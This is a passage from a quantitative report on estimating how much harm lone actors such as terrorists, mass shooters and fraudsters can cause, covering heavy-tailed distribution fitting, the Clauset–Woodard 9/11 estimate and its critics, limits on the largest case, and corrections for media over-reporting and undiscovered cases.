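| Privileged access | An organisation gave the actor permissions that outsiders lack | A bank trader |
| Control of a large system built by others | The actor can direct the whole system without anyone's approval | The sole administrator of a national payment network |

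Money has no level of its own because it matters through what it buys. It also seems to matter little in most lone-actor violence. Schuurman and colleagues found that only 13% of their cases raised extra funds, but they had no information for 29%. Infrastructure needs the strict test in the last row because almost everyone uses roads, banks and the internet. The word "large" also needs a cutoff, such as a minimum of 100,000 people served by the system.

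The result of the first test depends on the country. A rifle is an ordinary purchase in much of the United States but not in Britain, so the same weapon can be coded at different levels. The coder should therefore record the tool as well as the level.

Resources can change during preparation, so the simplest rule is to code them as they stood when it began. Anything the person already had counts as a resource, and time spent getting anything else counts as preparation time. Someone who takes a warehouse job to steal from the warehouse is coded as starting with ordinary resources, and the weeks spent getting hired count as preparation time. Training that a soldier received years before considering an attack counts as an existing skill and adds no preparation time.

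Without this rule, people who already have what they need seem to have prepared unusually fast. In the FBI study, 35% of the shooters already owned a gun that they did not seem to have acquired for the attack, and 73% had a known connection to the place they attacked. Only 14% approached or watched their target beforehand. Silver and colleagues think the rest mostly did not need to because they already knew the place, and shooters without a connection were more likely to do it.

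The resource level should also reflect what the actor could have used for that kind of harm, not only what they did use. Suppose a bank trader with wide permissions pads his expenses by $900, as any employee could. If the coder records only ordinary means because he needed nothing more, his small loss is missing from the privileged-access row. If the coder treats every petty case this way, only large thefts remain in that row, and privileged access looks more dangerous than it is. For the same reason, whoever codes resources should not see the losses, since they could easily mistake someone who stole $50 million for an expert.

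### A coding sheet for two invented frauds

A payroll clerk steals from her employer until auditors catch her. A former financial adviser prepares to sell shares in a property that does not exist, but police arrest him before the one-day event where he planned to take deposits.

| Entry | Clerk | Seller |
|---|---|---|
| Intention began | Unknown | 6 to 12 months before the arrest |
| Planning began | Unknown | 1 December 2024 to 10 January 2025 |
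| Preparation began | 1 to 7 March 2023 | 10 January to 10 February 2025 |
| Act | 31 March 2023 to 31 May 2024 | Planned for 1 June 2025 |
| Ending | Audit after the last theft | Arrest on 20 February 2025 |
| Length | 451 to 457 days | 111 to 142 days to the planned date |
| Active hours | 25 to 60 | 30 to 80 before the arrest |
| **Time window** | **Over a year** | **A month to a year** |
| Money | None needed | $6,000 in savings |
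| Skill | Routine bookkeeping | Years as a licensed adviser |
| Tools | Office computer | Home computer |
| Access | Payroll permissions for 300 staff | None |
| Others' infrastructure | Employer's payroll system, within her permissions | Public payment service, as a customer |
| **Resource level** | **Privileged access** | **Specialised skill or tools** |

The clerk falls in her assigned time window only if the thefts count as part of her time. Her preparation alone took 24 to 30 days, which would put her in the window between a day and a month. She may also have worked fewer hours than the seller, although her fraud lasted more than three times as long as his would have.

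The seller's case enters the distribution as an attempt with zero loss. Counting his time only up to his arrest would give 10 to 41 days, which would put about two-thirds of his case in the window of a day to a month, as a failed attempt by someone with little time.

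## Fitting a distribution dominated by its largest cases

Once an analyst has coded the cases, the simplest way to estimate an exceedance probability is to count. If 30 of 200 attempts killed at least five people, the estimate for five deaths is 15%. But counting gives 0% for anything above the largest case so far, which can't be right. To estimate the chance of a case larger than nearly all those on record, the analyst has to fit a curve to the large cases and extend it. The estimate then depends on the choice of curve, especially at the largest sizes, where there are the fewest cases to check it against.

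### Three curves for the tail

The simplest candidate is the power law. Above some threshold x_min, the density of cases is

p(x) = ((α − 1) / x_min) × (x / x_min)^−α

and the chance that a case above the threshold reaches at least x is

P(X ≥ x) = (x / x_min)^−(α − 1)

At α = 2.4, doubling the size divides this chance by 2^1.4, or about 2.6, whether the increase is from 10 deaths to 20 or from 1,000 to 2,000.

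The second candidate is the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the harm follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

p(x) ∝ (1/x) × exp(−(ln x − μ)² / 2σ²)

The third is the stretched exponential, in which λ sets the scale and a value of β below 1 gives a heavy tail:

p(x) ∝ x^(β − 1) × exp(−λx^β)

Under these two distributions, each doubling of size reduces the chance by a larger factor than the previous doubling did. Very large cases are therefore rarer than under a power law, although all three curves can be close over the range the data cover.

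A power law can have an infinite mean or variance, while the log-normal and the stretched exponential always have a finite mean and variance. If the power law's density is proportional to x^−α, its mean is an integral of x times x^−α, which is finite only if α is above 2. Its variance involves x² times x^−α and is finite only if α is above 3. If the mean is infinite, the average of a growing sample never settles, because ever larger cases keep pushing it up. If only the variance is infinite, the average does settle, but slowly.

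For α above 2, the mean is x_min × (α − 1)/(α − 2). With α = 2.4 and a threshold of ten deaths, the mean is 35 deaths. Among cases above the threshold, the largest tenth account for about half of all deaths.

### From 13,274 attacks to one probability

The best-known application to human violence is by Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*. They estimated the probability that at least one terrorist attack as large as 9/11 would happen somewhere in the world between 1968 and 2007. Their main database has 13,274 deadly attacks from those years. Each entry covers one target in one city on one day (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007, *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*), so the attacks of 11 September 2001 make up three entries. Clauset and Woodard used the New York entry, with 2,749 deaths, as the size of 9/11.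 They removed that entry before fitting, which left a set of 2007 truck bombings in Sinjar, Iraq, as the largest attack, with about 500 deaths.

They first had to choose the threshold. It had to be high enough to exclude small attacks that don't follow a power law, but low enough to keep useful data. For each candidate, they fitted a power law to the attacks above it and measured the largest gap between the fitted exceedance curve and the actual one. They kept the threshold with the smallest gap, which was ten deaths.

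The next step is to fit the tail by maximum likelihood, which means finding the α that makes the observed cases most probable. For continuous amounts such as money, the answer is a short formula, where n is the number of cases above the threshold:

α = 1 + n / Σ ln(x_i / x_min)

Suppose five frauds cost $10 million, $12 million, $15 million, $30 million and $100 million, and the threshold is $10 million. The natural logarithms of each cost divided by the threshold add up to 3.99, so α is 1 + 5/3.99, or 2.25. If the largest fraud had cost $1 billion instead, α would be 1.8, and the fitted distribution's mean would be infinite rather than finite. Deaths come in whole numbers and need a slightly different formula, but replacing x_min with x_min − ½ in this one gives a good approximation.

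*Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) compares maximum likelihood with the older practice of fitting a straight line to a histogram with logarithmic scales. On 10,000 simulated values with a true α of 2.5, maximum likelihood gave 2.50, while one of the straight-line methods gave 1.19 with a margin of error of only 0.02.

Clauset and Woodard then resampled the data to see how much the answer depended on which attacks happened to occur. They made 10,000 new lists, each as long as the original, by drawing attacks from it at random. An attack could appear more than once in a new list or not at all. They fitted the tail again on each list. About half of the lists gave a threshold of nine or ten deaths, but 15% gave four or five, and those had a heavier tail, with an average α of 2.21.

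For each list, the chance of at least one attack of size x is

1 − F(x)^(n + 1)

where F(x) is the fitted chance that an attack above the threshold kills fewer than x people, and n is the number of attacks above the threshold. The extra one stands for the attack they had removed. The final estimate is the average over all the lists, and their spread gives an interval.

Finally, they compared the three curves with a likelihood-ratio test, which checks whether the data are significantly more probable under one curve than another. Neither alternative fit significantly better or worse than the power law, so they reported all three.

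| Curve | Chance of at least one attack with 2,749 or more deaths, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, threshold chosen anew for each list | 35% | 18–67% |
| Power law, threshold fixed at ten deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% |

Clauset and Woodard concluded that 9/11 was not a statistical outlier, and any figure from 11% to 35% supports that. But someone who needs the probability itself, such as an insurer, has a threefold range that comes only from the choice of curve. A second database, which defines terrorism more broadly and includes 38,255 deadly attacks, gave a higher estimate of 53%, with an interval from 12% to 85%.

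### The same estimate by hand

The power-law figure is easy to check. Of the 13,274 deadly attacks, 994 killed at least ten people, which is 7.5%. An attack with 2,749 deaths is 275 times the threshold. The chance that any one deadly attack is that large is therefore

0.075 × 275^−1.4 ≈ 0.000029

or about 3 in 100,000. Multiplying by 13,274 gives an expected 0.38 such attacks, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^−0.38, or 32%. In the last ten years of the data, an average of 8.3% of deadly attacks killed at least ten people. With that share, the answer is 35%.

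Small changes in α have a large effect on the estimated chance of a 9/11-sized event. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman put the margin of error for α at 0.2 in their fit to an earlier version of the database. With the same 994 attacks, the chance is 69% at α = 2.2 and 12% at α = 2.6.

The threshold also matters, because a curve that fits the many small cases can be badly wrong about the large ones. If the power law with α = 2.4 started at one death, it would predict that 4% of deadly attacks kill ten or more, when 7.5% actually do, and the estimated chance of a 9/11-sized attack would be 18%.

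The estimated chance of a very large attack depends at least as much on the number of attacks as on the fitted curve. For the decade from 2012 to 2021, Clauset and Woodard's power law gave a 12% chance of a 9/11-sized attack if there were 400 deadly attacks a year, 46% if there were 2,000, and 94% if there were 10,000.

### What the critics disputed

The journal published the paper with six comments and a reply. Several critics thought the real tail might fall off faster than a power law. Mohler (2013), in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, looked at attacks with explosives, for which Clauset and Woodard had estimated a 37% chance of a 9/11-sized event. The fitted line did not fit the 40 to 50 deadliest bombings. When Mohler used a separate power law above 80 deaths, the estimate fell to about 4%. But he had chosen that threshold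 by eye, and he acknowledged that the 43 bombings above it might be too few.

Schoenberg (2013), in a comment with the same title, suggested borrowing a curve from the study of earthquakes, the tapered Pareto distribution. This is a power law multiplied by an exponential decline:

P(X ≥ x) = (x / x_min)^−(α − 1) × exp(−(x − x_min)/θ)

θ is roughly the size at which the decline begins. He thought that such a curve might make 9/11 an outlier after all. If θ is 1,000 deaths, for example, and α stays at 2.4, the hand calculation gives a chance of 2.4% instead of 32%. But the curves hardly differ where there are data. The plain power law predicts about four attacks with at least 500 deaths, and the tapered one predicts between two and three. The database has about two, which is compatible with either.

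In their *Rejoinder* (2013), Clauset and Woodard replied that more flexible curves can overfit by matching chance features of a handful of extreme cases. They conceded that statisticians had no settled way to choose among curves here, because moving the threshold changes the sample. They also favoured the power law because researchers had published mechanisms that would produce it.

The intervals may also be too narrow. In another of the comments, Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) ran Clauset and Woodard's code on simulated data for which they knew the true probability. They tried six set-ups with 1,000 simulated samples each. A 90% interval should contain the true probability in about 90% of samples. The intervals roughly did so in four set-ups, but in the other two they contained it in only 64% and 71% of samples.

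These calculations all assume that attacks are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. In his comment, Gill (2013) doubted this because terrorism in Western Europe declined sharply after groups such as the Provisional IRA disappeared, while other regions became more violent. White (2013), also in a comment, illustrated the risk of this assumption with the assassinations of American presidents. A forecaster in 1864 who relied on the record would have expected no assassinations over the next 40 years, but three presidents were killed by 1901. A forecaster in 1902 who relied on the previous 40 years would have expected five in the twentieth century, and there was one.

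Gill also pointed out that the databases consist mostly of attacks that took place, since attackers cancel some plots and governments don't always report the ones they stop. The 3 in 100,000 is therefore a chance per deadly attack, not per attempt.

### How many cases it takes

Clauset, Shalizi and Newman drew samples of 100 values from a power law, a log-normal and an exponential distribution, which doesn't have a heavy tail. All three samples looked roughly straight on logarithmic scales. They then applied a goodness-of-fit test, which simulates many samples from the fitted power law and rejects the power law if at most 10% of them fit worse than the original. With 100 values or fewer, the test typically did not reject the power law for any of the three distributions.

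Their rule of thumb is that estimating α takes at least 50 cases above the threshold. Finding the threshold took about 1,000 in their hardest tests. They also examined 24 real datasets that others had thought might follow a power law. The test did not reject a power law for 17 of them, but they could rule out the alternatives for only one, the frequency of words in *Moby Dick*. Terrorist attacks were among the undecided cases. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch had firmly rejected the log-normal for the same attacks using a different test, so the conclusion can depend on the test.

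The same difficulty arises with epidemics. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb argued from 72 historical epidemics that death tolls follow a power law. *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020) fits a log-normal distribution to the same 72 epidemics and simulates new data from it. Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, reports that the simulated data had the same statistical properties as the real data. A power law remained possible, but the data did not establish it.

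Most combinations of time window and resource level will have far fewer than 72 cases. With n cases, the standard error of α is about (α − 1)/√n. For the 14 rogue traders, an estimate of 2.0 would have a standard error of 0.27, so we could not tell from it whether the average loss is finite.

### Fits to people acting alone

Groups carried out most of the attacks in the terrorism databases, and there is no good reason to assume that α is the same for lone attackers. One mechanism Clauset and Woodard had in mind comes from *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks*. It derives an exponent of 2.5 from terrorist cells that merge and break apart, which a single person cannot do.

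However, *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations* (2009) found that attacks by large, experienced organisations are not significantly deadlier than those by small, inexperienced ones. The correlation between experience and deaths was −0.024. If this held down to one person, the group curve would also apply to lone attackers, but even a small organisation has more than one member.

*Forecasting the Severity of Mass Public Shootings in the United States* (Duwe, Sanders and colleagues, 2022) is the closest thing to a lone-actor fit for violence, since one person usually carries out such shootings. All 20 in the United States in 2025 had a single perpetrator, according to the Rockefeller Institute of Government's *Mass Public Shootings* (2026). The 2022 study adapted the methods used for 9/11 to 156 shootings from 1976 to 2018. Under mid-range assumptions, it gave a 35% chance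 of another shooting as deadly as the one in Las Vegas in 2017 before 2040. The 90% interval runs from 8% to 72%, and the forecast changes a good deal with the curve, the threshold and the future number of shootings. The data cover only mass public shootings in the United States and exclude people who planned one but never fired.

The ACFE survey allows a rough fit to the losses caused by the 1,050 people who committed fraud alone. Given the published quartiles and overall average, the top quarter of losses, those of $250,000 or more, must have averaged between $2.5 million and $2.7 million, about ten times that threshold. If these losses follow a power law with exponent α, the ratio of their average to the threshold is (α − 1)/(α − 2), so α is about 2.1.

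However, ACFE's cap on the largest losses lowers that average. The α that reproduces the published average is about 1.6 if the cap reduced the recorded losses of 2.5% of lone frauds, and about 1.7 if it reduced those of 1%. Lone fraud may therefore have a heavier tail than terrorism, whose α is 2.4. This estimate is rough because it assumes a power law without testing it, and because the survey's recording bias may make the fitted α too low.

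### Why the record grows with the number of attempts

Suppose that n attempts all come from the same power law. The expected number that reach at least M is n × (M / x_min)^−(α − 1). The record will typically be near the size that one attempt is expected to reach, so we can set this number to 1 and solve for M:

M = x_min × n^(1/(α − 1))

At α = 2.4, the exponent 1/(α − 1) is 0.71, so ten times as many attempts raise the typical record about fivefold, and a thousand times as many raise it about 140-fold. The expected record grows by the same factor if α is above 2. The same arithmetic would apply to attempts by many AI agent instances.

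For the 994 attacks with at least ten deaths, the formula gives a record of about 1,400 deaths, but the record could easily be much larger or smaller. It would exceed roughly 1,800 deaths in half of all possible histories with 994 such attacks, so a record of 2,749 is high but not extraordinary.

The record grows more slowly with the other curves. For a log-normal with σ = 2, the record rises about 28-fold between a thousand attempts and a million. For an ordinary exponential, every thousandfold increase in attempts adds the same amount to the record, about seven times the average case.

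When α is lower, the typical record grows much faster. If α is 1.6, as it may be for lone fraud, a thousand times as many attempts raise the typical record 100,000-fold. A record that starts at $10 million would reach $1 trillion, which is more than almost any employer could lose.

### Limits on the largest case

Every kind of harm has a maximum, but a plain power law has no upper limit. Mohler calculated how many people the deadliest attack could plausibly kill if Clauset and Woodard's power law were right. At α = 2.4, there is a 5% chance that the deadliest of 994 attacks kills more than about 12,000 people and a 1% chance that it kills more than about 37,000. At α = 2.2, the figures are 37,000 and 130,000. He asked whether an attack with a knife or a gun could kill 10,000 people. If not, the power law can't hold for those weapons at that size.

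Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, faced this problem with wars. Their data on 565 conflicts since the year 1 had such a heavy tail that the mean looked infinite, but no war can kill more people than are alive. They took the world population, 7.2 billion in 2015, as the upper limit H and rescaled past deaths to that population. Then they stretched the scale so that the limit moved to infinity:

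z = L − H × ln((H − y) / (H − L))

Here y is the number of deaths and L is the death toll of the smallest war they count. For wars far below the limit, z is almost the same as y. For a war that killed 19% of the world population, the largest share in their data, z is only 21% of the population, but for one that killed 90% it would be 230%. Since z has no upper limit, they could fit an ordinary heavy-tailed distribution to it and then convert the result back to deaths. The resulting mean is finite but at least 1.5 times the average of the recorded wars, because the record so far contains too few of the very largest wars.

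The limit on a single actor is often much closer to the data. For a payroll clerk who can reach at most $20 million, a theft of $10 million is half the limit, and z would be $13.9 million. Limits also vary between employers, so part of the heavy tail in fraud may come from some organisations being thousands of times larger than others, rather than from differences among the people who steal.

When α is below 2, the assumed limit on losses largely determines the average. The lone frauds above $250,000, with α = 1.6, are an example. If any loss beyond the limit is counted as equal to it, the same observed losses give an average of about $6.5 million with a limit of $100 million and about $43 million with a limit of $10 billion.

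Even with a limit, a distant extrapolation remains unsafe. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* includes a power-law estimate, which it labels naive, of the chance that a biological or chemical attack kills more than 5 billion people. Using an exceedance exponent of 0.5 from past attacks, the largest of which caused casualties in the thousands, it gives a chance of 0.000014 per attack. Applying Cirillo and Taleb's stretched scale, with 7.2 billion as the limit, lowers this only to about 0.000011. Almost all of the uncertainty lies in the assumption that one curve holds from a few thousand casualties to 5 billion, a range that contains no cases.

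## Correcting for the over-recording of famous cases

Fitting a curve to recorded cases assumes they are a fair sample of all cases, but they rarely are. An attack that kills thirty people makes the news around the world, while one that hurts nobody may get a paragraph in a local paper or nothing. This bias makes single actors look more dangerous than they are.

Some datasets include only cases that meet a size threshold. A list of mass shootings with at least four deaths has no cases with three, and a list of computer worms may leave out any that did little damage. This is a minor problem if the analyst knows the threshold and makes no claims about smaller cases.

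Other datasets have no fixed cutoff, but a case is more likely to be included if it is large or famous. Some online lists of mass shootings include only those with their own encyclopedia article. Whether anyone writes an article depends on the number of deaths, but also on the place, the victims and whether someone filmed the attack. Studies that keep only well-documented offenders, such as the one by Schuurman and colleagues, have a similar bias if reporters and investigators write more about the worst cases. Where fame is unrelated to the amount of harm, selecting for it leaves out cases without changing the shape of the curve.

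Many datasets also leave out failed and foiled attempts, which inflates the estimated chance of harm per attempt but doesn't affect the curve among harmful cases.

### How much the media miss

*Peering through the Kaleidoscope* (Behlendorf, Belur and Kumar, 2016) compared police files with three databases built from media reports: the American government's Worldwide Incident Tracking System (WITS), the South Asia Terrorism Portal (SATP), and the Global Terrorism Database (GTD). It covered attacks by Maoist insurgents in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh from 2005 to 2009, and applied one definition of terrorism to all four sources. When details were vague, the coders tended to treat two records as the same attack, so the databases' real coverage may be lower than the study reports.

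| Deaths in the attack | Police files | Also in WITS | Also in SATP | Also in GTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 497 | 96 (19%) | 51 (10%) | 7 (1%) |
| One | 284 | 141 (50%) | 104 (37%) | 6 (2%) |
| Two | 14 | 8 (57%) | 8 (57%) | 1 (7%) |
| Three or more | 11 | 11 (100%) | 11 (100%) | 5 (45%) |
| All | 806 | 256 (32%) | 174 (22%) | 19 (2%) |

In the police files, 38% of attacks killed someone and 1.4% killed at least three people. Among the attacks that also appear in WITS, the shares are 63% and 4.3%. WITS includes every attack that killed at least three people but omits many less deadly ones, so an analyst who relied on it would overestimate the chance of three or more deaths threefold. These were attacks by an organised group in rural India, so the percentages probably don't apply to lone attackers in countries with more reporters per attack.

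The size of the bias is disputed for Iraq, which had far more foreign press coverage. Ball and Price discuss two attempts to match American military records of killings with Iraq Body Count, a database built mainly from media reports, in *Revisiting the analysis of event size bias in the Iraq Body Count*. Both studies found matches in the database for about 95% of the largest events. For single-victim events, one study found matches for 17%, and the other, by Iraq Body Count itself, found matches for 74%.

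Ball and Price think the first study probably missed some matches and the second accepted too many. Matching is hard partly because some entries combine separate killings. One entry covers 35 bodies found across Baghdad in a day, and Iraq Body Count matched it to 27 military reports. Anyone fitting a tail to the database would treat this entry as one attack with 35 deaths.

Newspapers also favour larger events more strongly as distance from the newsroom grows. *Large scale analysis of violent death count in daily newspapers* (Casolino, 2020) examined reports of deaths in the archives of the *New York Times* and three Italian newspapers. For foreign events with two to ten deaths, the papers printed only about half as many articles as the pattern for larger events implied. In the Italian papers, the balance shifted towards larger events by 11% to 17% for every 1,000 kilometres from Rome. A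 worldwide dataset built from such reports will therefore have different gaps in different countries. Casolino had no complete list of events, so the estimate of the shortfall assumes that small and large events follow the same power law.

Banks have more control over what becomes public. *Using Loss Data to Quantify Operational Risk* (De Fontnouvelle, DeJesus-Rueff and colleagues, 2003) used two commercial databases of bank losses from fraud, lawsuits, failed systems and similar causes to estimate how likely a loss was to be recorded. A $5 million loss had an estimated 10% chance of appearing in the databases, an $86 million loss 50%, and a $500 million loss 80%. A loss may be missing because, for example, the bank settled the case confidentially or the press didn't find it interesting enough to report.

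### The effect on the tail exponent

Suppose that the true density of cases above the threshold falls as x^−α, and that the chance of recording a case rises as x^b, with b above zero. The density of recorded cases is proportional to the product of the two:

x^−α × x^b = x^−(α − b)

The recorded cases still follow a power law, so a good fit doesn't show that the record is unbiased. But the exponent is α − b instead of α, which makes the tail look heavier than it is. Casolino explains the distribution of deaths in newspaper articles with the same product of two power laws, one for the events and one for the newsroom's choices about what to report.

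The recorded chance that a case above the threshold reaches at least x is

(x / x_min)^−(α − b − 1)

With α = 2.4 and b = 0.3, the recorded exponent is 2.1. The recorded share of tail cases larger than 100 times the threshold is then 100^−1.1, or 0.63%, while the true share is 100^−1.4, or 0.16%. In general, the record overstates the chance of a case larger than x by a factor of (x / x_min)^b, which rises from about 2 at ten times the threshold to about 4 at a hundred times and 8 at a thousand times.

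Over-recording also raises the mean of the tail cases, from a true value of 3.5 times the threshold to a recorded value of 11 times. If b were 0.4 or more, the recorded distribution would have an infinite mean, although the true mean is finite.

The chance of recording a loss can't exceed 100%, so it can't keep rising as x^b. In the bank data, the chance rises fivefold between a $5 million loss and an $86 million loss, which corresponds to a b of about 0.57. Between $86 million and $500 million, b is only about 0.27. Above the size at which every loss is recorded, b is zero and the recorded curve falls at the true rate.

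### Estimating the recording chance along with the tail

A fixed entry threshold has a simple remedy. If a dataset contains only cases of size t or more, each case should contribute to the likelihood its probability given that it passed the threshold:

p(x_i) / P(X ≥ t)

This is a truncated likelihood. For a power law, the usual formula for α already accounts for the truncation if x_min is at or above t. A truncated likelihood requires knowing the threshold for every case. The bank databases, for example, include only losses of at least $1 million in the money of the time, so de Fontnouvelle and colleagues adjusted the threshold for inflation.

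Truncating at the threshold doesn't help if larger cases above it are still more likely to enter. The likelihood then also needs the recording chance r(x):

p(x_i) r(x_i) / ∫ p(x) r(x) dx

where the integral runs over all sizes from t upward. De Fontnouvelle and colleagues used this form, with an S-shaped curve for r(x), and estimated both parts together. In the raw data, one loss in a hundred exceeded $300 million. After the correction, the corresponding figure for all losses above $1 million was about $20 million.

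A correction that large depends heavily on the assumed form of the two curves. If r(x) rose exactly as x^b, the likelihood would depend only on α − b, so a true α of 2.4 with b = 0.3 would fit the data exactly as well as an α of 2.6 with b = 0.5. α and b can be separated only if recording levels off within the range of the data, or if there is evidence from outside the dataset.

Gillespie (2017), in *Estimating the number of casualties in the American Indian war*, shows how much the assumed curve can matter. He fitted a power law to the casualties in each battle or skirmish, together with this chance of recording one with w casualties:

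r(w) = 1 − exp(−λ − μ(w − 1))

Here λ sets the chance that a clash with one casualty was recorded, and μ sets how quickly that chance rises with the number of casualties. For Native American casualties, the chance started at about 1% and passed 95% at 57 casualties. The records contain 1,297 clashes with such casualties, but the model's estimate of the true number is about 20,551. When Gillespie replaced the power law with a log-normal, the median estimate of total Native American casualties rose from 66,000 to around a million. He attributes the extreme results to prior assumptions that may have been too loose, but the records alone were not enough to rule those results out.

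### Weighting the recorded cases

Another remedy is to count each recorded case as 1/r(x) cases. By the bank estimates, a recorded $5 million loss stands for ten such losses and a recorded $500 million loss for 1.25. With weights w_i, the formula for the tail exponent becomes

α = 1 + Σ w_i / Σ w_i ln(x_i / x_min)

The five hypothetical frauds of $10 million to $100 million had an unweighted α of 2.25. If the chance of recording a fraud rises as x^0.3, the weights fall from 1 for the smallest fraud to 0.5 for the largest, and α becomes 2.64.

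Only the relative chances of being recorded matter for α, because doubling every weight leaves the estimate unchanged. To estimate the total number of cases, the analyst needs the actual chances, which have to come from outside the dataset, for example from a comparison of media reports with police files like the one in Andhra Pradesh.

Weights from such a comparison may not stay accurate for long. WITS captured 37% of the attacks in the police files in 2005 but only 13% in 2006, so weights based on 2005 would have put the 2006 total at about a third of the police count. Weighting also can't correct for a type of case that the dataset never records, because there are no recorded cases to multiply.

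### Court, police and insurance files

It may be better to start from police, court or insurance files, which depend less on a case's fame. Police and courts have to open files even on minor cases, and insurers open them when someone makes a claim. Taking a random sample of these files can avoid selection by news coverage, but the analyst needs access to the full set and has to apply the same definition of an attempt throughout. Behlendorf and colleagues, for example, removed 630 of the 1,436 events that police had recorded in Andhra Pradesh, including looting and extortion without a political motive.

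Official files have gaps too. Between 9% and 13% of the attacks in each media database had no match in the police files. Many of these attacks were from 2008 and 2009, which may mean that the police recorded attacks less carefully over time. Behlendorf and colleagues also cite a comparison of sources on killings by right-wing extremists in the United States, in which the FBI had the shortest list because it used the strictest definition.

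For fraud, court files omit cases that employers settle privately, and insurance files omit losses that are uninsured or too small to claim. Insurance files therefore reintroduce a minimum loss size for inclusion, although the policy terms show what it is. None of these files includes undetected acts.

### Counting foiled plots

Estimating the chance of harm per attempt requires counting the attempts that did no harm. *Averting Tragedy* (Rocque, Gerdes and colleagues, 2022) reports 194 averted threats of mass public shootings in the United States from 2000 to 2019, against 97 completed shootings. If both lists were complete and every threat involved concrete steps, at most one attempt in three would have ended in a completed mass shooting. Any exceedance probability based on completed shootings would then have to fall by at least two-thirds. But some of the threats may have been only talk,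 and those don't count as attempts.

European governments report foiled attacks as well as completed ones. Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report (EU TE-SAT) 2025* (2025) lists 58 attacks for 2024, of which 34 were completed, 5 failed and 19 were foiled. The Irish Examiner's *Europol report warns of 'new phase' of terrorism hitting EU* (2026) gives 45 for 2025, of which 22 were completed, 3 failed and 20 were foiled. Over the two years, 54% of the attacks were completed. The figures include attacks by groups, although Europol's *EU TE-SAT 2026* (2026) attributes most of the attacks and plots in 2025 to lone actors or small cells.

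Merging a list of completed attacks with a list of foiled ones can leave out attacks that partly succeed. Silva and Greene-Colozzi (2022), in *What We Know About Foiled and Failed Mass School Shootings*, call a mass shooting completed if it killed at least four people, and use "foiled" and "failed" for cases without any casualties. A shooting that kills two people and wounds ten fits none of these categories, so the analyst also needs a list of attempted shootings with fewer than four deaths.

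Records of foiled plots are also biased. Riedman's *Four ways school shootings are averted* describes a study of 124 publicly reported potential school attacks from 2018 to 2023. A plot that the police stop with a quiet visit to a family may never reach such a list, and a person who buys a weapon and then gives up may leave no trace. A count of foiled plots therefore gives a minimum for the number of attempts and a maximum for the chance of harm per attempt.

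### When nearly all the largest cases are on record

A common reply is that these gaps hardly matter for the tail, because nearly all of the largest events are on record. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) makes this argument about wars. Its results stayed the same when the analysis kept only wars with at least 500,000 deaths, and removing 30% of the wars at random made no significant difference to the tail.

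The random removal is weak evidence because it gives every war the same chance of dropping out (b = 0), which leaves α unchanged by construction. A better test would remove small wars more often than large ones. Raising the threshold is more convincing because it discards the sizes where most of the missing cases should be.

For deaths from terrorism, the reply is probably right about the shape of the far tail, because WITS and SATP included all eleven attacks in the police files with three or more deaths, and the tail in Clauset and Woodard starts at ten deaths. But a database's definition of terrorism can still exclude a very large case. One of the two databases in Clauset and Woodard lists a 1994 massacre in Rwanda, with 1,180 reported deaths, as its second-largest event, while the other does not count it as terrorism.

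The recorded size of a large case can also be wrong. *The underreported death toll of wars* (2024), which draws on expert judgments, finds that undercounting is relatively worse for smaller events. But even for events with more than about 23,000 reported deaths, it estimates a 10% chance that the true figure is at least 4,000 higher.

The reply is weaker for financial losses. De Fontnouvelle and colleagues estimated that one in five bank losses of $500 million was missing from the records. A threshold high enough to guarantee complete records would leave few cases to fit.

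Even if the shape of the distribution is right, the rate per attempt can be badly wrong. Suppose Clauset and Woodard's main database includes every attack with at least ten deaths but only half of the smaller deadly attacks. The true total would then be 25,554 deadly attacks instead of 13,274, and the share with ten or more deaths would be 3.9% instead of 7.5%. The chance that a deadly attack is as large as 9/11 would fall from 2.9 to 1.5 in 100,000. If only half of all attempts kill anyone, the chance per attempt would be half of that.

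None of this changes α or the expected number of attacks of that size over the forty years, which stays at 0.38. The incomplete database is therefore enough to estimate how often such attacks happen, but not the risk from one attempt.

In the American Indian war data, the gap is much wider. If the estimate of 20,551 clashes is right, the records contain nearly all clashes with more than 57 Native American casualties but only 6% of clashes overall. The share of large clashes in the records would then be about 16 times their true share.

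The ACFE fraud survey has a similar problem because each examiner reported their largest recent case. If every examiner had investigated five frauds, the chance that the largest was in the top 1% of all frauds would be 1 − 0.99^5, or 4.9%. Far out in the tail, the survey would give the right exponent but overstate the share of large frauds about fivefold. It would put 97% of frauds above the true median instead of 50%, which is less than a twofold overstatement. Because the overstatement grows with size before it levels off, an α fitted to the middle of the survey's range would be too low.

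## Estimating successes that were never discovered

Corrections for fame start from acts that somebody noticed and linked to a person, so they can't add undiscovered successes. Leaving out these successes makes attempts look less dangerous than they are, while leaving out failures makes them look more dangerous. For example, if 40 of 100 known attempts succeeded and another 50 successes went unnoticed, the actual success rate is 60% (90 of 150) rather than 40%.

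### Which harms can stay hidden

A mass killing is very hard to hide because it leaves many bodies and many people looking for the missing. Single killings are easier to conceal. Lum and Ball (2015) point out in *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence* that killers often hide the crime and families may be afraid to report it. Homicide lists are therefore more likely to include well-known victims who died in daylight, in cities and in front of witnesses. Someone who kills one person at a time could reach a high total without any single event looking large.

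Fraud often stays hidden because whoever controls the accounts can disguise the shortfall. Espionage may not even leave a shortfall, since copying a document leaves the original in place. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offences. One of them, the Navy radioman John Walker, betrayed secrets for 20 years before his arrest in 1985. Some of the spies in case studies by Sandia National Laboratories evaded suspicion entirely.

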